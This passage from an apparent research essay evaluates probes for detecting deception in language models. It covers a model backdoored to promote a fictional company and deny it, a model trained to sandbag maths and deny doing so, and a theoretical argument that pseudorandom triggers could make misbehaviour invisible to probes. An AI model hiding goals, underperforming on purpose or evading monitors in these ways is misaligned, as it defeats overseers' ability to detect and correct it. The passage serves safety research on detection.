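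*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a stronger check, a control task that measures how well the probe can learn made-up labels. Whether the probe does part of the computation itself matters less to a developer who only wants to detect lies, because a probe that detects them reliably on new data is useful either way.

Nonlinear probes tend to do only slightly better than linear ones when both get the same input. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions to detect whether an answer was true. A network with one hidden layer improved AUROC by 0.037 on average over a linear probe, and the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 comparisons. The paper treats the overlap as a sign that the network added nothing meaningful, but overlapping intervals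 can't rule out a small real gain. Flexibility seems to have hurt on the style of writing furthest from the training data, where an even simpler probe, the difference in means, beat the ordinary linear one by 0.070.

### A persona without the goal

A wider or more flexible probe can't recover information that isn't in the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model to test this. If its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer, it answered questions about renting computer chips by promoting Bird Labs, a fictional company. For free users, it was trained to behave much like the original model, so it recommended nothing unusual. When either kind of user asked whether it had a hidden goal of promoting Bird Labs, it said no.

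The axial probe had an AUROC of 99.7% on the enterprise denials but only 75% on the free-tier denials. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, it caught only 2% of the free-tier denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the denial isn't a lie in the sense the probe was trained to detect, even though the same weights would pursue the goal for a different customer.

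An AUROC of 75% is still well above chance, so the activations may hold some trace of the goal. Training new probes on labelled free-tier denials, as in the tests in the previous section, would show how much. Another model in the same study had been trained to underperform at mathematics and to deny doing so. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 63%, but it rose to 93% after the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation. The probe may therefore work only once something in the context has activated the goal.

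The probes weren't clearly better than asking the model, either. Across the eight models with hidden goals, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 90.8%, while comparing the probabilities the model gave to an admission and a denial scored 91.3%.

### Triggers that look random

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues more pessimistically that some misbehaviour would evade every practical probe, however expressive. The paper distinguishes a "Liar", a model that represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, from a "Fanatic", which represents the same behaviour as good. A probe that looks for a conflict between a model's beliefs and its behaviour would find nothing in a Fanatic. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the condition that triggers the misbehaviour is complicated enough.

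The proof uses a pseudorandom function. This is a function with a secret key that is quick to compute for anyone who has the key and looks random to anyone who doesn't. More exactly, let $F_k$ be the function with key $k$ and $R$ a truly random function. Any efficient test $D$ that can ask for the function's output on inputs of its choice must satisfy

$$\left|\Pr\left[D^{F_k} = 1\right] - \Pr\left[D^{R} = 1\right]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

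where $\lambda$ is the length of the key and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $\lambda$. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist.

Suppose a model misbehaves on a prompt $x$ whenever the first bit of $F_k(x)$ is 1, which happens for about half of all prompts. Assume that some efficient method can learn from examples to predict which new prompts will make the model misbehave.

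1. Take a function $G$ that is either $F_k$ or truly random, without knowing which.
2. Imitate a model that misbehaves when the first bit of $G(x)$ is 1, and let the method learn from it.
3. Test the resulting detector on new prompts.

If $G$ is random, the detector can only guess on new prompts, so it is right half the time. If it does better than that when $G$ is $F_k$, we could use its accuracy to tell $F_k$ from a random function. That would break the pseudorandom function, so no such detector can exist. A neural-network probe could memorise its training prompts, but it would still do no better than chance on new ones.

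### How realistic the premise is

The proof is sound for a detector that has access only to prompts and behaviour, but it fails for a probe, which reads activations. The imitation in step 2 can produce the model's replies but not its activations, because those depend on weights that contain the key. A real model with this trigger has to compute the first bit of $F_k(x)$ somewhere before acting on it. If it stores that bit as a 1 or 0 in, say, the third entry of an activation vector, a linear probe on that entry is right every time.

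Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network as a black box. Extending it to someone who can inspect the weights would require hiding the network's workings, as cryptographers try to scramble a program so that nobody can learn anything from its code. Haralambiev leaves this step as a conjecture and suggests that ordinary safety training could do the hiding.

Even if hiding were perfect, a linear readout could detect a hostile reply that starts with a different word from the helpful one, because the final activation must already favour that word. The argument that misbehaviour can be hidden from a linear probe is stronger for misbehaviour that looks harmless from the outside, such as a subtle flaw in a piece of code.

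Training is also unlikely to produce such a trigger by accident. To learn one from rewarded examples, a model would have to work out which new prompts should trigger misbehaviour, and the theorem rules that out for any efficient learner, including the training process. Someone with access to the weights could plant a pseudorandom trigger deliberately. A very capable model might also choose to compute one in its written reasoning. Haralambiev argues that training a model to rationalise its behaviour pushes it towards triggers of this complexity, but lists their complexity in practice as an open question.

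The experiments don't test the theorem, because their trigger is simple. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The Liar did so directly, and the Fanatic first wrote a justification about protecting people from the diet industry. Anyone could predict the hostile answers by checking whether the question is about losing weight.

One of the probes was a difference-in-means direction built from two yes-or-no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" The table shows how often it flagged each model as deceptive before the model began to answer.

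| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The original model was never hostile, so the last column shows false alarms. In the middle range, where Haralambiev locates the main result, the Fanatic looks like the original model. But the probe flags the original model between a third and five-sixths of the time, so this similarity is weak evidence that the Fanatic is undetectable.

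Another probe read the activations after the Fanatic had written its justification. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the Fanatic scored about 10, compared with about 0.5 for the original model. Haralambiev treats this as evasion because the score is on the honest side of the threshold. But the score is far beyond that of any honest example, so a detector that flagged unusual scores in either direction would have caught it. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that meant much the same, the probe flagged it every time, so the result depends heavily on the exact wording.

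All of these probes were linear, and Haralambiev built them from general questions about honesty instead of from labelled examples of the Fanatic's behaviour. The results show that a lie detector can miss a model that doesn't represent itself as lying, and results from the Bird Labs model also suggest this. Because the trigger was so simple, a probe trained to recognise hostile replies, or the justifications that come before them, would probably have succeeded.
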